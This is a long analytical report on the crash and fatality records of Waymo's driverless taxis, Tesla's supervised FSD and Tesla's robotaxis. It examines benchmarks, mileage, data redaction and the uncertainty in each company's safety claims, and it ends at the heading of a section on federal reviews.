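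This benchmark matters because San Francisco accounts for less than a third of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes Waymo would expect if humans had driven those miles. If the benchmark is too high, Waymo has overstated its advantage. But even without San Francisco, the overall reduction in injury crashes is about 73 per cent, compared with 82 per cent when the city is included.

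The evidence on cyclists is less settled. Teoh and colleagues estimate that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists is 19 per cent above the human rate, while Waymo reports 86 per cent fewer cyclist injuries. Their estimate is based on three crashes, and its confidence interval runs from 62 per cent below the human rate to almost four times that rate. The count probably includes some contacts too minor to appear in police records, since Waymo has to report any crash involving a cyclist. Even so, the most favourable end of that range is a much smaller reduction than the one Waymo reports.

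### Company data and the choice of benchmark

One objection is that Waymo is evaluating its own safety. Its data can be downloaded and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed papers, though Waymo employees helped write those papers. The IIHS study is more independent, but Teoh and Kidd had previously worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind, and their study uses Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions. For overstated mileage to explain the whole IIHS result, Waymo would have to be reporting about three times its true miles, which seems very unlikely.

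Waymo also cites two studies, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that counted insurance claims made against the company by other people. Unlike Waymo's crash comparison, these counts partly reflect responsibility, because someone who drives into a stationary taxi usually has little basis for a claim. The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 per cent fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily-injury claims. The second covered about 25 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims.

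The second study also compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and found reductions of 86 and 90 per cent. Little of the difference therefore seems to come from comparing modern cars with an older human fleet that lacks features such as automatic emergency braking. People who own newer cars may also drive differently, but this would weaken Waymo's case only if they drove worse. Waymo contributed to both studies and says the second is still under peer review.

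Streetsblog USA argues that human driving is too low a bar, because human crash rates include people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating such a benchmark does not make a car "safe". Waymo says it cannot calculate a real crash rate for professional taxi drivers, or for the sober, attentive driver it uses as a standard in simulation, because nobody records how many miles either group drives. The existing benchmark measures what happens when a Waymo replaces an average car on the road, but not whether a careful, sober person would be safer in a robotaxi than driving.

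### A check without mileage

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have, without using mileage. It sets 828 automated-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 against a national sample of police-reported crashes for human drivers. The automated-car data cover every company that files reports, although Waymo accounts for most of the driverless cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, sorted the written crash descriptions into types.

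Two differences from human drivers appeared under every definition Jang tried. As a share of all crashes, those in which one vehicle turns across another's path were between a quarter and a half as common as they are for human drivers, and single-vehicle crashes were between a fifth and just over half as common. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, the automated car was in front about eight times as often as it was behind, while human drivers are in each position equally often.

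One would expect this pattern from the reductions that Waymo and IIHS report, but it can't confirm their size, since a fleet could have twice as many crashes of every type and show the same mix. The turning result also depends on the language model's classification of crash types, which was right only 74 per cent of the time where Jang could check it. In Jang's test, the model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the reports' coded fields showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, because its answers tended to follow the company's description of events. Jang therefore used the coded fields for the main rear-end result.

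The paper casts more doubt on claims about injuries. About half of driverless crashes involve an automated car with nobody in it, so fewer people can be hurt. Human drivers' crashes are more likely to injure someone, and Jang attributes about 42 per cent of that difference to empty cars.

Empty cars can't explain most of Waymo's advantage, however. Of the 64 driverless crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved empty Waymos, and those crashes caused injuries less than half as often as the rest. If they had caused injuries as often as the others, the reduction in injury crashes would have been roughly 74 per cent instead of 81. Airbags also deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's figures show the same 82 per cent reduction in airbag crashes as in injury crashes.

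### Deaths and serious injuries

By October 2026, three people had died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. The Los Angeles Times and Westword report that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the crashes.

The first crash happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. An empty Waymo had stopped at a red light with another car behind it when a human driver crashed into the vehicles from behind, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. One person and an animal died. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of Waymo's federal report, gives the Waymo's speed as 0 mph.

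In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the left rear corner of a Waymo and fell into the road. The Waymo was signaling a turn into a driveway and slowing for a pedestrian crossing it, according to a second Platform Aeronaut copy of a federal crash report. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

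In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six over 271 million miles. They were in two, not counting the Dallas crash, which happened later and in a city outside Waymo's comparison. This is encouraging, but a fleet that matched the human rate would have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time. Waymo's count includes fatal crashes that its cars did not cause, because the human rate also includes drivers who were not at fault.

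Later crashes could quickly increase the serious-injury count. On 26 July 2026, a collision involving a Waymo car near central Los Angeles injured several people, including a woman in critical condition, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Waymo says a sedan travelling at 47 to 50 mph hit a pedestrian and then swerved into the Waymo car (Los Angeles Times, *Multiple people injured in collision involving Waymo near downtown Los Angeles*, 2026). Police were still investigating.

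On 16 November an SUV crossed a junction in Phoenix and hit two Waymos waiting at the lights. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that one person had life-threatening injuries. Soha's *SUV phóng nhanh qua ngã tư, đâm văng 2 xe taxi* identifies that person as the SUV's driver and relays Waymo's claim that the SUV was doing more than 80 mph in a 35 mph zone. Waymo counts vehicles rather than crashes, so this crash could add two to its total. Together with the Los Angeles crash, it could double the count from three to six, even if no Waymo made a mistake.

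In the best-known case of a Waymo hitting someone, the car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. Teoh and colleagues describe the injuries as minor. NHTSA opened an investigation, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, and so did the NTSB. Investigators need to establish whether a careful human would have slowed down earlier near a school, which they can't determine from a crash rate.

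Waymo was the striking vehicle in 11 of the 64 driverless crashes in the IIHS study. The researchers judged it the main contributor in five crashes and possibly in another five. Waymo's software thus caused a minority of the crashes, but its engineers have the most to learn from those.

### The years with safety drivers

Waymo's comparison begins after the company removed the driver, so it leaves out the harm from earlier testing. Jang cites research on several companies' test crashes in California from 2014 to early 2017. It found that in most of them another driver hit the automated car from behind, usually when it was stopped or nearly stopped. Teoh and Kidd estimated in 2017 that Google's test cars, with trained drivers supervising, had 64 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers.

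Supervised testing continued after driverless service began. Of the 89 reportable Waymo crashes that IIHS identified from 2021 to 2024, 25 happened during supervised use. Waymo does not publish mileage for this driving, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate.

Safety drivers may have prevented some crashes by braking before the automated car could hit something. In the IIHS data, which cover all companies, the automated car was the striking vehicle in 4 of 53 reportable crashes with a driver on board, or 8 per cent. For driverless Waymos the figure was 17 per cent. However, the numbers are small and the companies tested on different streets. Even with a trained safety driver at the wheel, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018.

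### Harm outside the crash data

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways as well as snowy roads, and the company has had some of its most visible trouble on freeways. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports that California has now banned Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after a string of incidents, and that Waymo is suspending freeway driving everywhere. A low crash rate on city streets is not evidence against these restrictions.

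The comparison can't adjust for the time of day because the official human mileage is an annual average. This may make Waymo look slightly worse than it is. In the IIHS study, about 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes, and driving late at night is generally more dangerous. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than private cars do, a fairer benchmark would use a higher human crash rate.

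Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a driver swerves around a badly stopped Waymo and hits a cyclist, Waymo does not count the crash. This rule makes the comparison with human drivers fairer, since police records also omit vehicles that nobody hit. But software that stops in unusual places could cause more of these crashes than human drivers do, and the comparison would not include them.

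The crash rate also leaves out delays to ambulances. A Waymo that blocks an ambulance affects the rate only if something hits the Waymo. In response to concerns about unexpected stops, Waymo correctly says that its data include collisions with stopped cars, but the data don't capture the harm to a patient who reaches hospital late. The human benchmark likewise omits delays caused by human drivers. To compare these delays, researchers would need dispatch records showing how often Waymos and human drivers held up emergency vehicles and for how long.

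## Tesla's crash record with a supervising driver

Tesla claims that a car using FSD travels nine times as far between major collisions as the average American vehicle. Much of that advantage comes from counting different kinds of crash for the two groups and from comparing Teslas with much older cars. Cars using FSD have about half as many major collisions per mile as other Teslas on similar roads, and some of that difference may reflect when drivers choose to turn FSD on. Tesla publishes no death rate, and the public versions of the federal crash reports omit the data an outsider would need to calculate one.

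### What Tesla counts as a collision

Tesla updates its safety report every quarter, using data that its cars send back. The February 2026 figures below come from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) and the October figures from Tesla Mag.

| Miles per major collision | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla using FSD, driver supervising | 5.3 million | 6.0 million |
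| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.0 million |
| Tesla driven by hand, without them | 855,000 | 846,000 |
| Average US vehicle, as Tesla estimates it | 660,000 | 660,000 |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. In the October report, cars using FSD had 1,579 major collisions in 9.48 billion miles, or more than four a day. Tesla counts every collision regardless of fault, so other drivers will have caused many of them.

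A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as an explosive seat-belt tensioner. In a minor collision, no such restraint goes off, but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. These definitions suit crashes between vehicles better than crashes with pedestrians. When a two-tonne car hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 60 km/h, the car slows by only about 2 km/h. Unless a restraint goes off, Tesla's rates could exclude the crash, even if the pedestrian dies.

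Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the software was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, even if the driver had since taken over. The federal Standing General Order uses 30 seconds. At 60 mph, a car covers 440 feet in five seconds and half a mile in 30. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) argues that Tesla leaves out some crashes to which FSD contributed, because drivers can need more than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. But the longer window also includes crashes that a driver alone caused well after switching FSD off. Tesla has the data to publish both counts, which would show how much the choice of window matters.

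### The comparison with the average American vehicle

Tesla calculates the US average from two federal sources. It divides the distance all vehicles drive by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Cars are often towed even though their airbags didn't deploy, so Tesla is comparing its own airbag crashes with a broader group of crashes for everyone else.

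Reuters asked Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, to repeat the comparison using airbag crashes, which the federal data already included, for both Tesla and the average driver. Tesla was then claiming that cars using FSD or Autopilot went ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. Benedetti found that they went about three times as far, and two other researchers checked his calculations. In November 2025 Tesla removed Autopilot from the figures but kept the tow-truck benchmark. The same correction would reduce October's ninefold advantage to roughly threefold.

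That correction may go somewhat too far. It implies that the average American vehicle drives about 2 million miles between airbag crashes, as far as a manually driven Tesla with emergency braking and more than twice as far as an older Tesla without it. That figure looks too high, partly because Tesla's cars report airbag crashes even if nobody calls the police, while the federal sample includes only crashes that police recorded. Tesla also counts crashes that trigger seat-belt tensioners. It acknowledges that such differences may push its estimate up or down.

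The comparison also favours Tesla because its cars are newer. Reuters gives the average Tesla's age as 4.1 years, against 12.8 for all American vehicles, and most carmakers have added emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring since the older cars were built. Tesla's own group without active safety features consists of cars built before 2014, rather than new Teslas with the features switched off. Comparisons with either group are therefore of little help to someone deciding whether to use FSD in a new car.

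Tesla also had to estimate parts of the benchmark from its own fleet. The federal sources don't divide crashes between highways and other roads the way Tesla does, so the company assumed the national split matched that of manually driven Teslas. It estimated the national rate of minor collisions in the same way. Tesla's claim of seven times fewer minor collisions than average therefore uses no data on minor collisions in other makes of car.

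Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the method for Reuters called the result misleading marketing. Some also dismissed Tesla's claim that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year. The calculation assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas would replace every American vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each would be at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaced.

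### FSD against manual driving on similar roads

Tesla rightly calls the comparison with its own manually driven cars the most direct and statistically valid one. The European dashboard breaks this comparison down by road type for January to October 2025. Tesla spent several months checking the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, including whether each collision belonged under FSD or manual driving. Tesla's public safety report has had no comparable outside check.

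The table gives major collisions per million miles in North America. Arterials are main roads for through traffic, and urban collectors are the busier streets within towns. The manually driven cars all have active safety features.

| Type of road | FSD collisions | FSD rate | Manual rate | Difference | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% | −54% to −34% |
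| Arterial | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% | −78% to −55% |
| Urban collector | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% | −57% to −41% |
| Local street | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% | −55% to −21% |

Highways, where crashes are rarest, made up 63 per cent of FSD miles but only 46 per cent of manual miles. With all roads combined, the rate of major collisions was 61 per cent lower with FSD than with manual driving, but the mix of roads accounts for part of that gap. If people had driven the same distance by hand on the same mix of roads as FSD, they would have had about 750 major collisions. Cars using FSD had 382, or 49 per cent fewer.

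Tesla could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the scene, so it does not present the results as causal estimates. If owners drive by hand in heavy rain or at awkward junctions, crashes in those conditions count as manual ones. Koopman mentions reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. He adds that people who pay for FSD may be older or wealthier than other owners, or live where the roads are better.

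Manual miles on arterials would have to be about three times as dangerous as FSD miles on arterials to explain the whole difference. On local streets they would have to be only 1.7 times as dangerous, which is easier to believe. Drivers also seem to be most selective about using FSD on local streets, which account for 11 per cent of manual miles but only 4 per cent of FSD miles.

The cars may differ as well. Tesla limits the FSD figures to vehicles with Hardware 4, the computer it introduced in 2023. The manual group covers about 25 billion miles in ten months, which suggests it includes older Teslas. A better study would compare the same cars and owners with FSD on and off, on the same stretches of road, in similar weather and at similar hours. Tesla says it can't yet match its fleet data to all of these conditions, but it could at least limit both groups to Hardware 4.

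The dashboard's changes over time are harder to explain by drivers' choices about when to use FSD. On urban collectors, the rate of major collisions with FSD fell by 43 per cent between 2024 and 2025, while the manual rate barely changed. The falls on arterials and local streets were about as large but could be due to chance. The software probably improved on city streets, unless drivers became much more selective about using it within a year. If anything, they seem to have become less selective, since the share of FSD miles driven on those streets rose.

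The same data make Tesla's decision to widen access in early 2024 look worse. In the first half of that year, FSD cars had 30 major collisions in 32.6 million miles on urban collectors, or 0.92 per million miles, against 0.78 for manual driving. Tesla says its early samples are too small for such differences to mean much, and this one could be chance. But at the rate FSD reached in 2025, the cars would have had about 12 collisions over that distance. When Tesla gave out free trials that spring, its own figures showed no safety advantage on these streets, at least for cars with the newest computer.

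Some of Tesla's other measures look even better. Emergency braking activated 74 to 84 per cent less often with FSD than in manual driving. This could mean that the cars got into fewer dangerous situations, but FSD and the emergency braking system rely on the same cameras. If the cameras miss an obstacle, the car may hit it without either system braking, and the figure would not show the failure.

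Tesla also has results from European customers. According to DonanımHaber's *Tesla'dan Avrupa'da FSD hamlesi*, cars using FSD in five countries had 12 collisions between April and August 2026, while manually driven Teslas had 627. Tesla says FSD had 4.1 times fewer collisions over the same distance. EVwire reports that Reuters verified the counts and that Tesla's ratio in July was 5.2. Because FSD had only 12 collisions, the true ratio could be anywhere from a little over two to about eight. Even the low end would be a large benefit, but European drivers also choose when to use FSD, which may explain some of the difference.

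### Judging the car and driver together

In its European filing, Tesla treats FSD's collision rates as results for the car and driver together. Tesla says this combination is safer than manual driving "even when individual performance metrics may not reflect perfection".

Tesla's executives describe its crash figures as a comparison between FSD and human drivers. The researchers who spoke to Reuters objected that the cars using FSD also have a human driver supervising.

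In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief said that a car on FSD was ten times safer, and in November Musk told shareholders that Tesla almost felt comfortable letting people text while driving. The first claim does not support the second, because the joint crash rate of the car and its supervising driver no longer applies if the driver texts. Much of that rate may depend on the driver's attention.

### How reliable the data are

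Koopman says Tesla received no data from several fatal crashes because the damage to the car was too severe. Data from crashes in manually driven Teslas is lost in the same way, so the missing data should distort the comparison between FSD and manually driven Teslas less than the comparison with the national average. It would still favour FSD if a larger share of FSD crashes were that severe. Koopman also mentions the Benavides lawsuit, over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which Tesla claimed not to have crash data that the car had sent.

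*A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes how Tesla changed its past figures. Its quarterly reports once gave separate rates for manual driving with and without active safety features, but in January 2022 Tesla revised the old reports to fit two new categories, with and without Autopilot. Goodall, a civil engineer, later said that FSD seemed to do "fairly well" on the surface but that he had little faith in the numbers because of "Tesla's past deceptions" (quoted in a Verge article, copy at thevergenews.pages.dev). His distrust is understandable, but it isn't evidence that the new figures are wrong, and the Dutch check partly addresses it.

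Koopman concluded that the November 2025 report showed nothing useful about FSD's safety, and that a fair comparison might show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving. That was reasonable for a report that separated only highways from other roads. It seems too harsh for the dashboard Tesla published in September 2026, which has finer road classes and raw counts. FSD could still be no safer than manual driving, but then its use on easier miles would have to explain a twofold difference in crash rates on similar roads.

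Federal reports allow a rough check on Tesla's totals. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 950 Tesla crashes with airbag deployments from January to September 2026, 414 of them off highways. This count includes Autopilot as well as FSD and uses the 30-second window, so it should be larger than Tesla's own. But Tesla's count is larger, at 1,579 major collisions in a year, or about 1,200 in nine months. Crashes in Canada, late reports and seat-belt tensioners may explain the difference. Tesla may also have failed to report some crashes, a possibility NHTSA is investigating.

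Over the year to October, Tesla's overall figure for FSD improved from 5.1 million to 6.0 million miles per major collision, even though riskier off-highway driving grew from 36 to 42 per cent of the total. Motorhead argues that FSD is becoming less safe, because off-highway airbag crashes rose by 186 per cent in a year and highway ones by 160 per cent. But those increases don't account for mileage, which more than doubled in eight months, from 4.4 billion FSD miles in Tesla's February report to 9.48 billion in its October report.

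### Deaths with FSD engaged

Autopilot and FSD are different systems, so deaths involving each should be counted separately. NHTSA's summary closing its first Autopilot inquiry describes Autopilot as cruise control that responds to traffic, combined with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot does not make turns at junctions. It was engaged in the Florida crash that killed a 22-year-old woman and led to a $243 million verdict against Tesla in 2025, which the company has appealed. Autopilot crashes show how badly people can supervise, but they are not part of FSD's record.

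Investigators have linked FSD itself to two early deaths. In November 2023 a Model Y using FSD struck and killed a 71-year-old woman on a freeway in Rimrock, Arizona. She had got out of a car to help direct traffic around an earlier crash, and the sun was low. Hers is the pedestrian death in NHTSA's inquiry into poor visibility.

In April 2024 a Model S hit and killed a 28-year-old motorcyclist in Monroe, near Seattle. The driver told police that he had been using Autopilot and looking at his phone. Investigators later established from the car's data that FSD was engaged, so relying on the driver's account would have wrongly attributed the death to Autopilot.

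Both crashes happened because the software missed the person and the driver failed to correct it. In Arizona, the glare may have made the woman hard for both the cameras and the driver to see. A supervising driver gives much less protection when the conditions that interfere with the cameras also affect human eyes.

Even less public data exists on injuries. Tesla's airbag counts don't show who was hurt, and NHTSA's figure of 23 injuries covers only the reports the agency had when it opened its traffic-violation inquiry.

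### Why nobody outside Tesla can count the deaths

Tesla files about 85 per cent of all American reports on crashes involving Level 2 systems, nearly 4,000 so far. Lambert (2026), a writer for the electric-car site Electrek, found in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla had redacted the crash description in 99.9 per cent of them. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Lambert matches Tesla's reports to fatal crashes in the local news using the unredacted details, such as the city, vehicle, time and speed.

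Tesla reported a record 236 crashes for July 2026, up from 135 in March. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) identified four fatal crashes among them, which killed seven people. Tesla had marked all four "Verified Engaged", which means its data confirmed that a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The status does not show which system was on or whether it was still driving when the danger arose.

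One of the four happened in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, on 12 July. A Model 3 working as a ride-hailing car turned left in front of a motorcycle. The crash killed the motorcyclist, his passenger and a passenger in the Tesla. Autopilot can't make such a turn, so either FSD was making the turn or the driver had taken over in the half-minute before the crash. The public version of Tesla's report doesn't show which.

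In August a Model Y crossed the grass median of a New Jersey freeway, hit a tree and then collided head-on with an SUV, killing its driver. In *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, Lambert (2026) matched this crash to another "Verified Engaged" report. But the Tesla's driver may have taken control before the car left the road, as UA.News notes in *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash*. Police said only that the driver had lost control.

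Two fatal crashes in October 2025 are ambiguous for another reason. In Arizona and Florida, Teslas stopped in the middle of freeways at night and other vehicles hit them. TechRadar raises the possibility that the software braked for an obstacle that did not exist. The drivers may equally have fallen asleep or become ill, in which case the cars may have stopped because the drivers didn't respond to warnings. Tesla designed that stop as a safety measure, but stopping in a dark freeway lane is dangerous.

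In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported that the same kind of matching had identified three more fatal crashes. They too could say only that "Autopilot or FSD" had been engaged. Including these crashes in FSD's total could attribute to FSD Autopilot's failures or a driver's mistake after switching it off, while excluding them could leave out deaths that FSD caused.

As of October 2026, the private website Tesla Death listed 104 deaths with Autopilot and six with FSD. The FSD count is almost certainly too low. FSD had driven 16.7 billion miles by then, which would result in about 180 deaths at the national rate that RAND used. Even if FSD reduced deaths as much as Tesla claims it reduces major collisions, there would have been about 20. The site also files ambiguous crashes under Autopilot, including the ones in Maryland and New Jersey.

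One reason Tesla gives for leaving deaths out of its safety report is that a car's sensors can't detect whether someone died. That is true, but Koopman points out that Tesla has to report deaths to NHTSA anyway, and it also knows about many of them from lawsuits. It could publish a count of fatal crashes for each system, with a separate line for those in which the driver had already taken over.

NHTSA can read the redacted descriptions, but its order doesn't require mileage. In a June letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the agency to collect the distance driven, the type of road, the operating conditions and the data behind any public safety claim. They also asked why it lets Tesla redact so much. NHTSA has described its reporting order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. A single alarming report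 can warn of a defect, but calculating a death rate requires complete counts of deaths and the miles driven.

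## Tesla's robotaxis as a test of what supervised miles taught

Tesla's robotaxis drive with nobody in the driver's seat, so they are better evidence about the software than a supervised crash rate. If billions of supervised miles had taught the software to drive alone, Tesla should have been able to remove the driver quickly and in many places at once. Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expected roughly that. Reuters reports that in January 2025 he promised robotaxis in Austin, Texas, by June and described the software as a "generalized AI solution" that needed no detailed local maps. In July he predicted that the service would reach half the US population by the end of the year, but when the year ended, Tesla still had an employee aboard every robotaxi.

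### From a dozen cars to the Cybercab

Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) reports that Tesla launched the service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars. They drove only in daytime, inside a zone in South Austin, and carried influencers and investors Tesla had picked. Quartz describes two of the videos these riders posted. In one, a car hesitated during a left turn and then drove on the wrong side of the street for a few seconds. In the other, a rider asked to get out and the car stopped in the middle of a crosswalk.

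A Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat while others watched remotely, and either could take control. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* explains that because Tesla had moved its supervisor out of the driver's seat, the service counted as automated driving, and Tesla had to report its crashes to NHTSA on that basis.

Tesla began rides with no employee aboard on 22 January 2026, but only in some cars. A Reuters reporter still saw human monitors in some Austin cars that spring. In April, Tesla announced service in Dallas and Houston. Reuters journalists who tried it there found long waits, and in Dallas the car three times dropped one of them about 15 minutes' walk from his destination, which was inside the advertised area. Musk claimed in January that Tesla had 500 robotaxis in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, but the Bay Area cars had human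 drivers.

The fleet grew much faster after that. The Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals, entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September. It reached Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026), and Tesla announced a December launch in Miami.

| Date | Tesla's robotaxi fleet | Who supervised |
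|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | about 12 cars in Austin | an employee in every car, and remote staff |
| May 2026 | about 50 cars in Austin | employees in some cars, and remote staff |
| 9 October 2026 | 739 cars registered in Texas | remote staff on driverless rides |
| 25 November 2026 | 1,556 cars registered in Texas | remote staff on driverless rides |

The last two figures come from the state's register of automated vehicles, as reported in Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*. The register shows how many cars a company is allowed to run, but many of Tesla's seem to be parked. Hale (2026) notes in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that riders had logged only 518 of those Cybercabs by late November. Weekly driverless mileage also grew much more slowly than the registered fleet. Tesla's public counter rose by about 530,000 miles in the week to 25 October and by about 550,000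 a week over the following month, while the fleet grew by some 60 per cent.

### How Tesla prepared the Austin zone

For months before the Austin launch, Tesla filmed the stop lights, road signs and other features of the zone, although Musk had dismissed Waymo's "very localized solutions" as fragile. Labelers annotated the video so that the software could handle passenger pickups and emergency vehicles there. Three former employees told Reuters that the labeling staff in Utah doubled to about 300 in the six months before the launch and worked mainly on Austin. One of them said the company had trained the car for particular maneuvers on particular streets, and added, "You can't get creative outside of that."

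Tesla had prepared for its 2024 Cybercab unveiling in a similar way. About 20 prototypes drove guests around a film studio lot, on a route that staff had driven every night for weeks. Labelers had spent hundreds of hours marking kerbs and lines.

This casts some doubt on the idea that supervised miles were enough. By the end of 2024 FSD had driven about 3 billion miles, yet Tesla still put months of work into a small part of one city where owners could already use the software. But a careful company might do the same even with very good software before removing the person who caught its mistakes. The former employees could see how much work went into the zone, but not how the cars would have driven without that work.

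Tesla also gated its rollout by keeping the driverless cars off highways and lengthening their hours in steps. Austin's cars were running until midnight by October 2026, and Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that round-the-clock driverless service began in Dallas on 11 November. Where Tesla lacks permits for driverless cars, it tests Cybercabs with steering wheels and trained drivers, much as Waymo did at first.

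### The first 14 crashes

By February 2026 Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin. Gioino (2026) compares these with an estimated 800,000 miles driven by mid-January in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, which gives one crash every 57,000 miles. Human drivers have about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so the robotaxis appear to crash eight or nine times as often. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) makes the same comparison.

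Comparing crashes reported under the federal order with police-reported crashes doesn't work, because the order covers contacts that few people would report to the police. Tesla's latest batch of five included two cars that backed into objects, one at 1 mph and the other at 2 mph. A third crash involved a bus while the Tesla was stationary. In the most worrying crash, a car drove straight into a fixed object at 17 mph.

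Gioino's headline figure of four times worse is based on Tesla's estimate that a human has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. But neither of the two reversing bumps would meet Tesla's threshold for a minor collision, a speed change of about 5 mph. Electrek tried adding unreported crashes to the police figure and got roughly one crash every 200,000 miles for human drivers. Even this estimate may leave out the lightest contacts.

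Waymo files reports under the same federal order, so it is a better comparison. In October 2025 Electrek divided Waymo's 125 million driverless miles by its 1,267 reported crashes and got one crash every 98,600 miles. Tesla's cars crashed about 1.7 times as often, even with an employee aboard to prevent crashes. But Tesla had only 14 crashes, so its true rate could be anywhere from one every 34,000 miles to one every 104,000, a range that just includes Waymo's figure. The comparison probably favors Tesla, because most of Waymo's reports date from before June 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report some minor contacts.

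Tesla also revised its early reports after filing them. It first described a July 2025 collision with an SUV as causing only property damage, and five months later added that someone had gone to hospital.

### Crashes without a monitor aboard

By the end of September 2026 the total had risen to 43 crashes, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. Motorhead puts the driverless distance at nearly 2 million miles, or one crash about every 83,000 miles. Removing the monitor did not visibly worsen the crash record.

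On the reported figures, the driverless crash rate fell by about two-thirds in September, which is more than chance would usually produce, although late reports may raise that month's count. The cars had 18 crashes in roughly their first million miles, by the end of August, and six in nearly a million more. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports the total Tesla claimed in late July, and *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reports the total it claimed on 3 September. Motorhead argues that the rate got worse, because driverless crashes went from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but mileage grew even faster.

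Most of the crashes were minor. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) gives a median speed before impact of 1 mph across all 43 crashes, and UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026) gives a maximum of 29 mph. In one crash, a Cybercab with a passenger drove over a raised edge in a car park, crossed the sidewalk and dropped off the kerb. A human driver might also do that, though probably not often.

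Tesla's first Robotaxi Safety Report covers 3.1 million driverless miles from 22 January to 18 October. It lists no injuries, no airbag deployments, and no pedestrians or cyclists hit. Tesla would expect human drivers to have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) points out that the injury count includes only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact, so it leaves out one in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and a person went to hospital.

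This is still a good result. Even if the estimate for human drivers were halved to leave out crashes that someone else started, a fleet that matched them would have a clean record only about 1 per cent of the time. But the result applies to a small set of streets without highways, and 68 per cent of the miles come from Austin, the city Tesla had prepared most thoroughly. Another 20 per cent come from Dallas, so there is little evidence from Houston, Orlando, Tampa and Miami.

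### Remote drivers

A remote operator may drive a driverless Tesla for part of a trip. Remote operators were steering in five of the 43 crashes. In four of those five, the robotaxi had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over. Three of the five happened after Tesla began running cars without monitors. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Waymo says its remote staff only advise the software.

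Remote driving makes the crash rate harder to interpret. Operators who watch moving cars and correct dangerous errors provide some of the safety, as the customer does in a supervised Tesla. The crash rate mostly measures the software if operators only rescue cars that are already stuck. At the launch, remote monitors could take over a moving car. Mileage totals do not show how often they still do so, or how many cars each monitor watches.

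### The federal reviews

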